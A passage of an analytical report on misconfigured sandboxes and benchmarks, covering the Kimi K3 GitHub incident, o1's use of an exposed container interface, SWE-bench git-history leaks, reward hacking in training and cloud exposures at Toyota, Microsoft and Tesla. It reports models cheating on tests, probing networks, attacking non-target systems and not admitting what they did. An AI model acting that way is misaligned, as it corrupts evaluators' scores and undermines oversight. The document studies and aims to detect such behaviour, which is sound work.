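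A proxy can filter traffic by website name, and some proxies also check what the agent requests from the site, but they can only filter traffic that goes through them. In the earlier version of Docker's sandboxes that *Network policies* covers, all other outside connections are blocked, so programs have to use the proxy. In the standard setup that LangWatch's *Networking and egress* describes, an agent can bypass the proxy and connect directly. LangWatch records these connections but doesn't block them unless the customer chooses the Cilium plugin. Both products have a proxy with an allowlist, but only Docker's can't be bypassed by default, and this difference doesn't show as long as the agent's programs use the proxy.

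Name lookup is easy to forget because it happens before the connection that people are trying to control. A lookup that leaves the sandbox is itself an outgoing message, even if the filter blocks the connection that follows. Docker's sandboxes therefore send all lookups to an internal service that applies the network policy. In Hawk's most restrictive setup, the sandbox receives only placeholder addresses, and a proxy outside the sandbox makes the real connection. Filtering lookups isn't enough, because a program that already has an address doesn't need to look it up.

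### An allowlist that included the answers

A rule can also work as written and still allow too much. On 7 August 2026, the security company Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had found a cybersecurity test's answers on GitHub. Frontier had run the test with Inspect. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier had not meant to give the model any internet access.

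The sandbox blocked most websites, but its allowlist for package maintenance included GitHub, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The test's official files, including the solutions, are on GitHub. Kimi K3 explored the network, found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the files with an ordinary command and read the answers.

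ComplexDiscovery concludes that the incident was not an escape, which seems right, since the model made a connection that the rules allowed. In early coverage, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that the model "broke out" of the test environment. The next day, Frontier clarified that the sandbox had not given the model unrestricted internet access.

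Moonshot has not given its own account of the incident, and it declined to comment when a Chinese newspaper asked, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). The same article quotes Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, published on 27 July, which warns that more capable agents explore their environments more aggressively and may try to cheat. Moonshot trains its agents in small virtual machines, partly because their unexpected actions had repeatedly crashed ordinary containers. Virtual machines would not have helped Frontier, because an allowlist that includes GitHub has the same effect inside one.

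Frontier and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about who was responsible for the list. Frontier says it used Inspect's default settings unchanged. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure Inspect for their own needs, using its published guidance. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also blamed the model, arguing that it lacked the internal safeguards that should have stopped it from using the gap. Frontier sells model evaluations, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the model's behaviour instead of its own setup.

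The two accounts of the settings could both be true, since a default can be too permissive for a particular test and the person running the test can be responsible for changing it. UK AISI has written that it built its sandboxing tools partly because existing ones were too limited, for example by keeping agents off the internet. A tool designed for many kinds of tests can't have a default that suits all of them. Whoever was responsible, the actual setting differed from what Frontier expected, and the test ran normally.

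This mistake is harder to find than a fully open network. A test connection to an ordinary website would have been refused, so the tester would have concluded that the sandbox was closed. Even someone who read the list of allowed sites might have approved it, because GitHub is a normal source of packages, unless they knew that the answers were there too. The best clue was probably the log of what the agent downloaded, but a log that recorded only site names would have shown just a permitted connection to GitHub.

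Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July, so Frontier probably found the problem within weeks of starting its tests. If the list really was part of Inspect's default settings, other users may have had it for longer.

Hawk's strict proxy, an example of a narrower rule, generally permits downloads from sites on its allowlist and refuses uploads to them. By default, this would not have prevented the Kimi K3 incident, because METR deliberately lets agents copy code from GitHub. But a user can limit the agent to particular projects on GitHub, and the proxy records the path of each request as well as the site. A rule that permitted only the packages the test needed would have kept the agent from getting the answers. However, somebody has to list those packages, and each one they forget causes a failure.

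### GitLab's argument about trusted services

GitLab, which runs a software development platform, argues more broadly that an allowlist is not a trust boundary. Its example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in a package service they were allowed to use. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* summarises the argument. Once a service is on the allowlist, its weaknesses become weaknesses of the sandbox, and an agent can look for them, which an ordinary build program would not do.

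GitLab uses an allowlist in its own agent platform and isn't arguing against them. Allowing one service still exposes far fewer weaknesses than allowing the whole internet. A narrower list would have solved Frontier's problem, but it doesn't solve this one. If an administrator follows good advice and replaces GitHub and several package servers with a single internal service, the sandbox then depends on that service having no serious flaws.

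A filter on the sandbox covers connections that leave the sandbox, but the package service makes its own connections from another machine, under that machine's rules. The same was true of the target machines in some of Irregular's tests, so an administrator has to check the outgoing access of every machine the agent is allowed to contact.

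## Test environments that let models succeed without solving the task

Kimi K3 downloaded the answers to Frontier's test through an open network path, and its result could have been mistaken for skill. OpenAI had described a similar problem two years earlier in its *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for an early reasoning model. In one capture-the-flag test, the model had to break into software running in a container, but a bug in the test infrastructure had kept the container from starting. The model couldn't connect, so it searched the network for its target and found an interface that a misconfiguration had left accessible. This interface managed all the containers on the host machine. After failing to repair the broken container, the model used the interface to start a new copy that printed the flag.

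The model found the open path because its target was unreachable, as in some of Irregular's tests. This time it also got the flag, so the score alone would not have revealed that the target was unreachable or that the path was open.

OpenAI discovered the episode because its staff were reading samples of the model's work to learn how it approached such tasks. The system card describes the behaviour as benign troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gathering more access when its goal proved impossible. It doesn't say how long the interface had been open. Outsiders abuse the same kind of interface when companies expose it to the internet, but their victims may complain, whereas the only visible result here was a correct answer.

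A leak can be simple. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its capture-the-flag tasks in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident.

### Later fixes in SWE-bench's repositories

The best-documented leak of this kind affected SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task gives the agent a description of a bug and a copy of the project from just before its developers fixed that bug. Hidden tests check whether the agent's change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presents a subset of 500 tasks that professional programmers screened for fairness.

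The projects use Git, which records every saved version of the code. SWE-bench's maintainers had set each project back to the version with the bug, and they believed their code removed the later versions. Some remained, so an agent could search the project's history, find the change that fixed the bug and copy it.

This mistake is easy to make because of how Git works. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that going back to an older version doesn't delete the newer ones. Git keeps them until a separate clean-up, which by default leaves anything recent in place. Someone who opens the project folder sees only the old code, as intended.

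Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the leak on the benchmark's public issue page in September 2025, with examples from agents' transcripts. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 was fixing a bug in a Python testing tool. It found that the bug was already fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, so the answers had presumably been readable for about a year.

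The maintainers estimated that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that overall trends still held. But they based this on a quick preliminary search, and they had no automatic way to check old transcripts. They thought the leak had stayed hidden partly because only recent models had begun to use it. CAISI's results support a low estimate for models of that period. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified transcripts, Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes, but CAISI found no run in which the model read the fix for its task.

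In November, SWE-bench (2025) published another check, which measured how often agents' submissions contained the official fix word for word. The average for SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, and no submission exceeded 13% except one at 78.7%. That submission's file had 1,736 extra entries, most of them probably official solutions included by mistake. Among the 500 entries that counted, the match rate was about 3%.

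This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller leak. The maintainers plan to question a submission only if more than 20% of its fixes are exact matches, so an agent that copied one fix in ten, or reworded what it copied, would not stand out. An exact match doesn't prove copying, because a short fix may have only one natural form.

The maintainers repaired the benchmark by releasing new container images without the later versions. This did not help people who had already downloaded the old images, who included the company behind the coding tool Cursor, according to Jain in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same leak reappeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed as a successor. In May 2026, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* found that the official versions of all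 four agent benchmarks it used were still vulnerable, through either leaked history or web search.

### Why a higher score raises no questions

A score records whether the agent reached the answer, but not how. Suppose an agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs, and its developer then trains a new version that fixes 62 and copies the answers to another 10. The developer sees the score rise from 60 to 72, which is what the training was meant to achieve. If a fault in the test software had instead lowered the new version's score by 10 points, the developer would probably have checked the failed runs to find out why.

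Benchmark builders also often look for mistakes by examining failed runs. When Dan and colleagues overhauled SWE-Bench Pro, one of their audits had an AI model read each failed run and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This audit did not cover runs that passed. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of these, 403 had a type of defect that makes correct solutions fail, and only 56 had a type that makes the task too easy or lets an incomplete solution pass.

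Defects that block correct solutions may be more common. Another audit did look for leaked solutions, and many of its warnings were wrong. But the count leaves out the two most serious leaks, the project history and the open network, because Dan and colleagues fixed those for every task at once.

An evaluator may not know that its setting is unusual. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. CAISI had opened the network so that agents could install packages, and the benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting. CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had published. It could not have learned this from its own scores, because a score doesn't indicate whether the agent had internet access.

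CAISI's *Background* to its findings defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, whatever the model understood. This avoids the question of whether an agent does anything wrong by looking up a fix, since a programmer would be sensible to use a solution somebody had already found. The definition is right for judging a score, because a real bug that nobody has fixed yet has no answer to copy, so success by copying is weak evidence of how the agent would do on one. A leaked fix also puts models that solve the task as intended at a disadvantage in comparisons.

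### When training rewards the use of a leak

The same faults do more damage in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the environment contains the answer, the model can learn to look for answers. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

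The SWE-bench leak had this effect in at least one experiment. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training another model, Qwen3-32B, in environments that still contained the later fixes. The developers counted the commands that search a project's history and found that the model tended to get its rewards by looking at future changes. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in early training runs, including a model that found a finished copy of the missing code in a folder of build files and moved it into place. In both cases, the developers then removed the leaked material.

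Anthropic's environments had problems on a larger scale. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In February, it had discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It let the flagged environments back into training only after they were fixed.

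The 10% figure covers both tasks that are impossible to solve and tasks that models can pass without solving. It leaves out some flawed environments that got past Anthropic's checks. Others stayed in training for longer because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about them.

Reviewers who make these decisions get uneven feedback. Wrongly upholding a warning removes a working environment from training, and the person who built it will probably object. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning, training continues and the model's scores may rise. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

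The sandbox misconfigurations that Anthropic later found in its own evaluations could also have distorted scores, even though the models that used them didn't compromise any outside system.

To test how such faults affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that training on faulty environments can cause harmful behaviour, but the model was exposed to a higher concentration of them than usual. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but the experiment can't establish that.

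Gui argues that models' habit of looking for answers is a "learned shortcut" from leaky training environments, not a sign of intelligence. He gave nine recent models 20 hard tasks from large software projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. They usually began by trying to solve the task, then searched the project's history when they got stuck. Some went on to search Git's internal storage and the rest of the disk. Models rarely searched for answers on the easier problems.

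These results show that the habit persists when there is nothing to find. They don't show where it came from, because Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks. The training experiments are better evidence of its origin. Gui's most severe category also includes commands that list installed packages and libraries, which a programmer might run for ordinary reasons. Rates from different studies are hard to compare, because the MiMo report counts a request for a project's full history as a sign of cheating, whereas Gui treats the same command as normal work.

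### How often agents take the shortcut

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its cybersecurity tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, by searching the web for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, or probing the test software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI examined five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI used an automated monitor to find the attempts and treats its figures as lower bounds.

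Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they didn't consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the action. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. This assurance is reasonable but depends on the reviewers recognising every shortcut. The review also takes time that outside testers may not have before a release.

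Attempts are much more common than successes, at least for the older models that CAISI studied. On 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task with an answer from the internet and one in which o3 did. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 was the only model that succeeded by reading a newer version of the code, which it did twice.

Some newer models do this far more often. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the official fix on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. By contrast, when Dan and colleagues left the network open for the later Claude Opus 5, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code.

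Cheating attempts don't rise steadily from one model generation to the next. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Telling a real gain from a leak

The most direct test is to close off the shortcut and rerun the same tasks. Jain did this by removing the project history and blocking all network access except to package servers.

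| Model | Points lost on SWE-bench Multilingual | Points lost on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.5 | 20.7 |

With the paths open, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, scored 74.7%. With them closed, the scores fell to 73.0% and 54.0%. A reader could not have told from the original scores alone that they were too high. Cursor had a commercial reason to be pleased with Composer's original result, but Jain still reported that his own company's model had the largest drop.

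The drop is smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. The auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, which is about 55 of its 87 points. Closing the paths lowered its score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself but looked up the answer anyway. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and that it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

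The transcript shows how often the agent used the open path, and rerunning the tests with that path closed shows how much of the score depended on it. An evaluator who only reran the tests on a strong model might see almost no change in the score and miss that the model regularly used the path.

A score can also drop when the model wasn't exploiting leaks. According to CAISI, agents use the internet mostly to install packages, and an agent that can't install what it needs may fail at a task it understands. Results also vary by chance between runs. Chance should turn some failures into successes as well, so it helps to count changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues describe another group's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's successes into failures and only 15 of its failures into successes, an imbalance that chance alone would be very unlikely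 to produce.

If a task has no legitimate solution, an evaluator can tell from a single pass that the agent found another way. OpenAI's broken container was an accidental example. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have since built impossible tasks on purpose by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so that an agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

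Impossible tasks don't show how much an ordinary score depends on a leak, since an agent may behave differently when it can solve the task honestly. If the agent fails, there may still be a leak that it didn't try. An impossible task can also push an agent toward systems it shouldn't touch, so anyone who uses one deliberately should be sure that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable.

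Evaluators can also read the successful runs. CAISI gave its AI reviewers the intended solution to each task and, in early versions, had them mark any success that differed from it. This should work well for a case like OpenAI's, where the model got the flag by an unexpected route. It works less well for SWE-bench, where a copied fix is identical to the intended one, so the warning sign is a solution that matches too closely.

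Some undeserved passes involve no leak. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate shortcuts, such as fetching the official test file, from passes that merely reveal a weak check. In one example, an agent put its tests in the wrong file and still passed, which blocking network access would not have prevented.

Blocking one shortcut may also lead agents to another, so a score can still be too high after the evaluator has fixed the network. When they had no network access, some agents in Dan and colleagues' tests couldn't download a software component, so they forged one inside the sandbox. The forgeries passed when the grading program ran in that same sandbox, but failed when it ran in a fresh container with only the agent's submitted changes.

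Even in a perfectly closed sandbox, the model may remember the answer. The fixes in these benchmarks had been public for a long time, and developers train models on large amounts of public code. No network rule or transcript will reliably reveal this, because the model can reproduce a memorised fix without looking anything up. Tests built from private projects are less prone to this problem, as long as the code has stayed out of the training data. Cursor prefers such tests for a different reason: they don't need the same restrictions, so agents can use their tools as they would in real work.

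## Cloud storage and container interfaces left open for months or years

The open network in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for about six months, and the leaked fixes in SWE-bench for about a year. Such delays also happen outside AI testing, a young field where people work fast. Companies were already leaving customer data and management tools open to the internet before anyone ran these tests, and some of those mistakes lasted much longer.

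### Toyota's customer data

On 12 May 2023, Toyota disclosed that vehicle data from about 2.15 million users in Japan had been publicly available for about ten years. The data could include the locations of cars and the identification numbers of devices inside them, according to Reuters' *Toyota says more than 2 million face risk of vehicle data* (2023). Toyota had meant to keep the data private, but an employee apparently set the access level to "public", according to ITPro's *Cloud system error left Toyota customer data exposed for ten years*.

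Toyota then checked every cloud environment run by Toyota Connected, the company that manages this data for it, and announced on 31 May that it had found two more exposures. One involved device numbers and map updates from the navigation systems of about 260,000 customers in Japan. This data doesn't identify anyone on its own. The other included names, addresses and phone numbers of customers in several countries in Asia and Oceania, but Toyota didn't say how many customers were affected.

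SC Media's *Over 2.1M Toyota Japan customers' data exposed in decade-long breach* gives the exact dates for the first exposure and for some video recorded outside the vehicles. Toyota's statement gives the rest.

| Data | Open from | Open until | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle locations and device numbers | 6 November 2013 | 17 April 2023 | 9 years 5 months |
| Video recorded outside vehicles | 14 November 2016 | 4 April 2023 | 6 years 4 months |
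| Navigation device numbers and map updates | 9 February 2015 | 12 May 2023 | 8 years 3 months |
| Overseas customers' contact details | October 2016 | May 2023 | About 6½ years |

Drivers had no way to notice any of this. Their connected services kept working because public storage handles a company's own requests just as private storage does. By the time Toyota announced the navigation exposure, it had already shut down the services that used that system, so nobody may have had a reason to look at the storage anymore.

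Toyota explained the causes in its July report on preventing a repeat, *再発防止策のご報告* (2023). An employee had made a server public through a misunderstanding, and staff had put personal data on a server that was already public. One person could make a server public without approval, and Toyota Connected had no system for checking that decision. Employees who managed the server in later years, and others who worked near them, didn't notice the problem.

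Toyota blames this partly on a poor understanding of privacy and security, and has promised more training. Training may help a little, but even an employee who knew every rule would have had to open the access settings to find the fault, because the files and the service showed no sign of it.

The report's other explanation is more convincing. Toyota had given Toyota Connected rules for handling personal data but hadn't properly checked that it followed them. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar gap in oversight. Toyota Connected must now report to Toyota twice a year, and a monitoring system continuously checks the settings of all its cloud environments, so it can find faults that haven't broken anything.

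Toyota did not say in either of its later statements who discovered the first exposure. It found the other two by searching for exposures. Toyota also reported no evidence that anyone had misused the data, but this is only mildly reassuring because someone who copied the data would have had no reason to tell the company.

### Microsoft's storage link

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published some image-recognition models and put a link on the project's GitHub page so people could download them. The link also let anyone who had it read, change or delete everything in the storage account.

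Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

Microsoft (2023) confirms that the link was too permissive and exposed the two backups and the messages. It also confirms that Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023 and that Microsoft had closed the link by 24 June. Microsoft says the account held no customer data. Its statement doesn't give the volume of data, the number of messages or the date the exposure began, so those figures come from Wiz. By Wiz's dates, the exposure lasted two years and 11 months.

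The link was also due to expire on 5 October 2021, and on 6 October somebody extended it to 2051, perhaps because downloads had stopped working or because somebody had made a note of the date. The same team dealt with this restrictive limit within about a day but left the excess access in place for almost another two years. The form for creating such a link has fields for its scope and permissions as well as its expiry date, so the extension was also a chance to notice the larger mistake.

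Blocked access can last longer when the people responsible already know about it. After Microsoft revoked the link, nobody put a working link on GitHub until 7 July, so the published download was presumably broken for 13 days.

An administrator who inspected the storage account would have seen it listed as private. The researchers had used a SAS token, a signed web address that gives access to anyone who has it. A user's browser creates the most common kind without registering it in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so administrators have no list of these tokens. They can log their use, but they must turn logging on for each storage account and pay for it.

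Microsoft had one direct warning, when its regular rescan of all its public GitHub projects for exposed credentials detected the link. But the finding was marked as a false positive, and Microsoft doesn't say who or what marked it. Anthropic's reviewers made the same kind of mistake with faulty training environments.

Microsoft says that Azure had no security flaw and that users have to create and manage SAS tokens properly, but Wiz thinks this type of token is unsafe for sharing files with outsiders because administrators can't track it. Revoking a token is also awkward because administrators have to replace the key that signed it, which disables every other token signed with that key.

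Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less, which works for a single transfer but not for a public download page. Wiz sells tools for finding such problems, but its argument is better here. It suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account. The researchers could then have made the same mistake with the link without exposing anyone's private files, although outsiders could still have altered the models.

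More than one team at Microsoft had overly permissive SAS tokens. In April 2025, Trend Micro described some connected with the distribution of a program called PC Manager, based on research it had done in 2023. Microsoft has since fixed the problems.

### Cryptocurrency mining at Tesla

Excess access can also cost its owner money, which ought to make it easier to notice. *Tesla Hackers Hijacked Amazon Cloud Account to Mine Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2018) reports that in January 2018 the security company RedLock found login credentials on the open internet for an Amazon cloud account that turned out to be Tesla's. Someone else was already using the account to mine cryptocurrency, which consumes a lot of computing power.

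The credentials were in a Kubernetes management console. Presumably only Tesla's engineers were supposed to use it, but it had no password, so anyone who found it could get in. The open management interface that OpenAI's o1 found during a test was the same general kind of mistake.

The engineers would have noticed a forgotten or broken password the next time they tried to log in, but with no password set, the console opened as usual. The mining might eventually have exposed the intruders through a higher bill or slower machines, but they deliberately used little computing power.

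Tesla began fixing the problem within hours of hearing about it and finished in about two business days. RedLock didn't know how long the intruders had been there, and Hackett doesn't say when the console was first exposed. The case therefore can't show how long such faults last.

The size of the exposure is also unclear. The intruders could have reached stored data about how Tesla's vehicles ran and what servicing they needed, but RedLock chose not to examine the data closely. Tesla said the impact seemed to be limited to test cars that its engineers used.

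### What internet scans can count

RedLock found hundreds of Kubernetes consoles without passwords, according to TechTarget. Computer Weekly's *Unprotected Kubernetes consoles expose firms to cryptojacking* reports that the insurer Aviva and the SIM card maker Gemalto, like Tesla, had such consoles.

Scans for open databases have produced much larger numbers. *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) cites a count from early 2015 of more than 40,000 MongoDB databases that anyone on the internet could read without logging in. One of them contained millions of Mexican voting records. For other systems, including Redis and memcached, the count reached hundreds of thousands.

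A scan can show that a system is open, but not whether its owner intended it to be. RedLock estimated in 2018 that 58% of organisations using public cloud services had exposed at least one storage service. Some may have done so on purpose, as Microsoft's researchers did with their models, so the share that did so by mistake is probably lower.

Scans also can't find restrictive misconfigurations, because a server that wrongly refuses its own users looks the same from outside as one that refuses only strangers. The number of open systems a scan finds therefore can't show whether people make systems too open more often than too closed.

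A scan can also miss open systems if it checks only one kind of internet address. Most computers can use both the older IPv4 and the newer IPv6. Dietrich and colleagues cite research in which the same machines left poorly protected services open more often over IPv6. An administrator who tested only the IPv4 address could wrongly conclude that such a machine was closed.

### What administrators say about their mistakes

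Most misconfigurations never appear in a scan or a news report, so Dietrich and colleagues asked the people who make them. They interviewed six system operators in online chats, then used the answers to design a survey that ran for 30 days in the summer of 2017. In the survey, 221 current and former operators gave usable answers.

Of these, 170 (77%) said they had misconfigured something in a way that affected security. When the survey listed 12 types of mistake, the number who admitted to at least one rose to 196 (89%). On average, operators had made more than four of the listed types and had seen more than eight. Only 68 (31%) said one of their mistakes had led to a security incident.

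The interviews suggest that operators find these mistakes through incidents, during audits, or by accident. One operator, for example, was searching a shared drive and came across files that should not have been there. The interviewees had not learned of these mistakes from users who couldn't do their work.

That is partly because the researchers defined a security misconfiguration as an error that lets an attacker affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A firewall that wrongly blocks a colleague usually doesn't count. The survey is good evidence that operators make many mistakes that never cause an incident, but it can't be used to compare permissive mistakes with restrictive ones.

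Dietrich and colleagues suggest that countless undiscovered problems may exist in internet-connected systems. They are probably right, but their survey doesn't measure this, because operators can report only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The sample was also self-selected, and almost half of the respondents worked in Germany.

The survey helps explain why misconfigurations happen and persist. In it, 77% of the operators had seen misconfigurations where one person had sole responsibility for the system, and 73% had seen ones where quality checks were insufficient. Toyota's report describes both conditions. One interviewee, a database administrator, said that getting a new system to work usually matters more than finding out which settings would make it secure. Another, soon after leaving school and with very little training, had configured a firewall badly and exposed a hospital's internal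 systems.

Discovering a misconfiguration before anyone exploits it seems to change an organisation less than an incident does. About 71% of respondents thought their company's security had improved after somebody discovered a misconfiguration, but 53% said an incident had a greater effect. A permissive fault that an auditor finds and corrects quickly may therefore change little about how the company works.

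### Refused requests and the records they leave

Restrictive faults leave a different kind of record because people ask for help with them. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* found that administrators resolved 38.1% of access problems by granting too much access. Shen, Shan and Zhou explain in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that these cases came from online forums and mailing lists. Each case began when someone couldn't get access, and the researchers could then check whether the fix had granted too much.

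The 38.1% figure probably doesn't apply to all repairs. Administrators tend to ask strangers for help with difficult problems, and they may fix easy ones correctly without telling anyone.

Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user couldn't download a video from a file server, and the server logged only that permission was denied. The administrator tried several changes, some of which gave more people access to the files than necessary. The cause was a single setting that blocked files with certain names. If the log message had included that setting, the administrator could have made a narrower fix.

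The study covered five widely used server programs. Under the default settings, they recorded nothing at 14% to 65% of the places in their code where they could refuse access, depending on the program. The messages they did record often left out who had made the request or what they had tried to do.

They then built a tool to improve the messages and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. The administrators made 27 insecure repairs with the original messages and one with the improved messages. They also found the cause in 64% less time with the improved messages. The researchers were testing their own tool, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it matches their results with *Multiview*.

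The Internet Society published an analysis of more than 251,000 posts about security and privacy written from 2008 to 2024 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Authentication and access control were the most common source of trouble with cloud configuration. People usually go to the site to get something working, so they are unlikely to mention a permissive setting that causes them no trouble.

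### Why published cases can't give a typical duration

The Toyota and Microsoft exposures, which lasted ten years and three years, are not a random sample of permissive faults, so they may overstate how long such faults usually last. A company that leaves a test file open for a week and then notices will rarely announce it, and no newspaper would report it. Restrictive faults almost never get published unless they bring down a widely used service.

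Even a thorough audit would give a distorted picture of how often people make each mistake. The number of faults in place at any moment is roughly the rate at which people create them multiplied by how long they last:

faults in place = new faults per year × average duration in years

Suppose a company makes 100 restrictive mistakes and 100 permissive ones every year. Users report the restrictive ones, so those last a day on average, while the permissive ones last a year. On an average day, the company has about 100 × 1/365, or 0.27, restrictive mistakes in place and 100 permissive ones. An auditor would find about 365 permissive mistakes for every restrictive one and might wrongly conclude that nearly all the mistakes the staff make are permissive.

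The same effect makes a typical permissive fault seem to last longer than it does. If half of those 100 yearly mistakes lasted a week and half lasted five years, the company would have about one short-lived fault and 250 long-lived ones at any time. Nearly every fault the auditor found would last five years, even though half of all the mistakes lasted only a week.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because nobody can count undiscovered faults. A list of Toyota's known exposures compiled on 1 May 2023 would have left out the navigation data and the overseas customers' details, although both had already been open for more than six years. Including faults that are never found would raise the average further, but no study of reported incidents can estimate by how much.

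These biases don't cancel out predictably, so these records can't establish how long permissive faults last on average or how common they are relative to restrictive ones. Because breach reports begin with excess access and forum posts begin with refusals, comparing the number of breaches with the number of complaints would mostly measure how people report each kind of fault.

The cases do support the narrower claim that a permissive fault can last for years in a system that legitimate users rely on every day, at large companies with security staff. One well-documented example is enough to establish that. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted in 1975 that excess access could go unnoticed in normal use, and the Toyota and Microsoft cases fit the prediction closely.

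Microsoft's link is the best evidence on relative duration because it avoids much of the selection problem. Wiz published the link's history because the link granted excess access, not because of how quickly Microsoft dealt with its expiry. The history simply included the expiry date. However, this is only one link, and a team can plan for an expiry date, unlike a typing error.

How long a permissive misconfiguration lasts can also depend largely on which outsider finds it and what they want. Dietrich and colleagues mention attackers who exploit a misconfiguration to deface a website and embarrass its operators, who find out quickly. Tesla's intruders stayed quiet because they wanted to keep using the computers. Wiz and RedLock reported what they found because that is their business. In each of these cases, the misconfiguration caused no trouble for legitimate users.

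### Whether safer defaults have helped

Operators in Dietrich and colleagues' survey cited the use of default settings more often than any other technical cause of misconfiguration. This suggests vendors could prevent many mistakes if their products denied access by default. Tesla's console is a plausible example, because the engineers would have had to set a password if the software had refused to start without one.

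A closed default would have helped Toyota and Microsoft less. A Toyota employee made a server public through a misunderstanding, and Microsoft researchers deliberately created a link to an account that was otherwise private. Both had to give someone access and gave too much. Toyota's plan to block public settings that don't meet its rules addresses this better than a closed default, because the block still applies after someone changes the default.

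New defaults may also leave existing settings unchanged. Vendors don't want an update to break working systems, which is why one of the agent tools described earlier treats a missing allowlist as permission to reach everything. A server made public in 2013 could stay public no matter how often the defaults for new servers improved.

Fixing the existing systems is harder. Dietrich and colleagues cite research in which large campaigns to notify owners substantially reduced the number of misconfigured machines that attackers could use to amplify traffic. But a 2016 study found only a temporary improvement for exposed Redis and memcached systems. Apparently, some owners reopened systems they had closed, or new open systems replaced the old ones.

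Microsoft said in 2023 that it would keep building its recommendations into the default settings for storage accounts. It also extended scanning of public GitHub code to flag any SAS token with excessive permissions or a very late expiry date. Either change could have reduced the problem, but Microsoft's statement came too early to include results.

More recent studies show that permissive settings were still common in 2025. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) examined 193 public configurations of widely used web applications on Docker Hub, a site where people share ready-made containers, and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of the configurations (37%). After receiving reports of these vulnerabilities, the maintainers confirmed 54 and fixed 44. Bufalino and colleagues found the same year that 84% of published Kubernetes applications had no active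 network policy.

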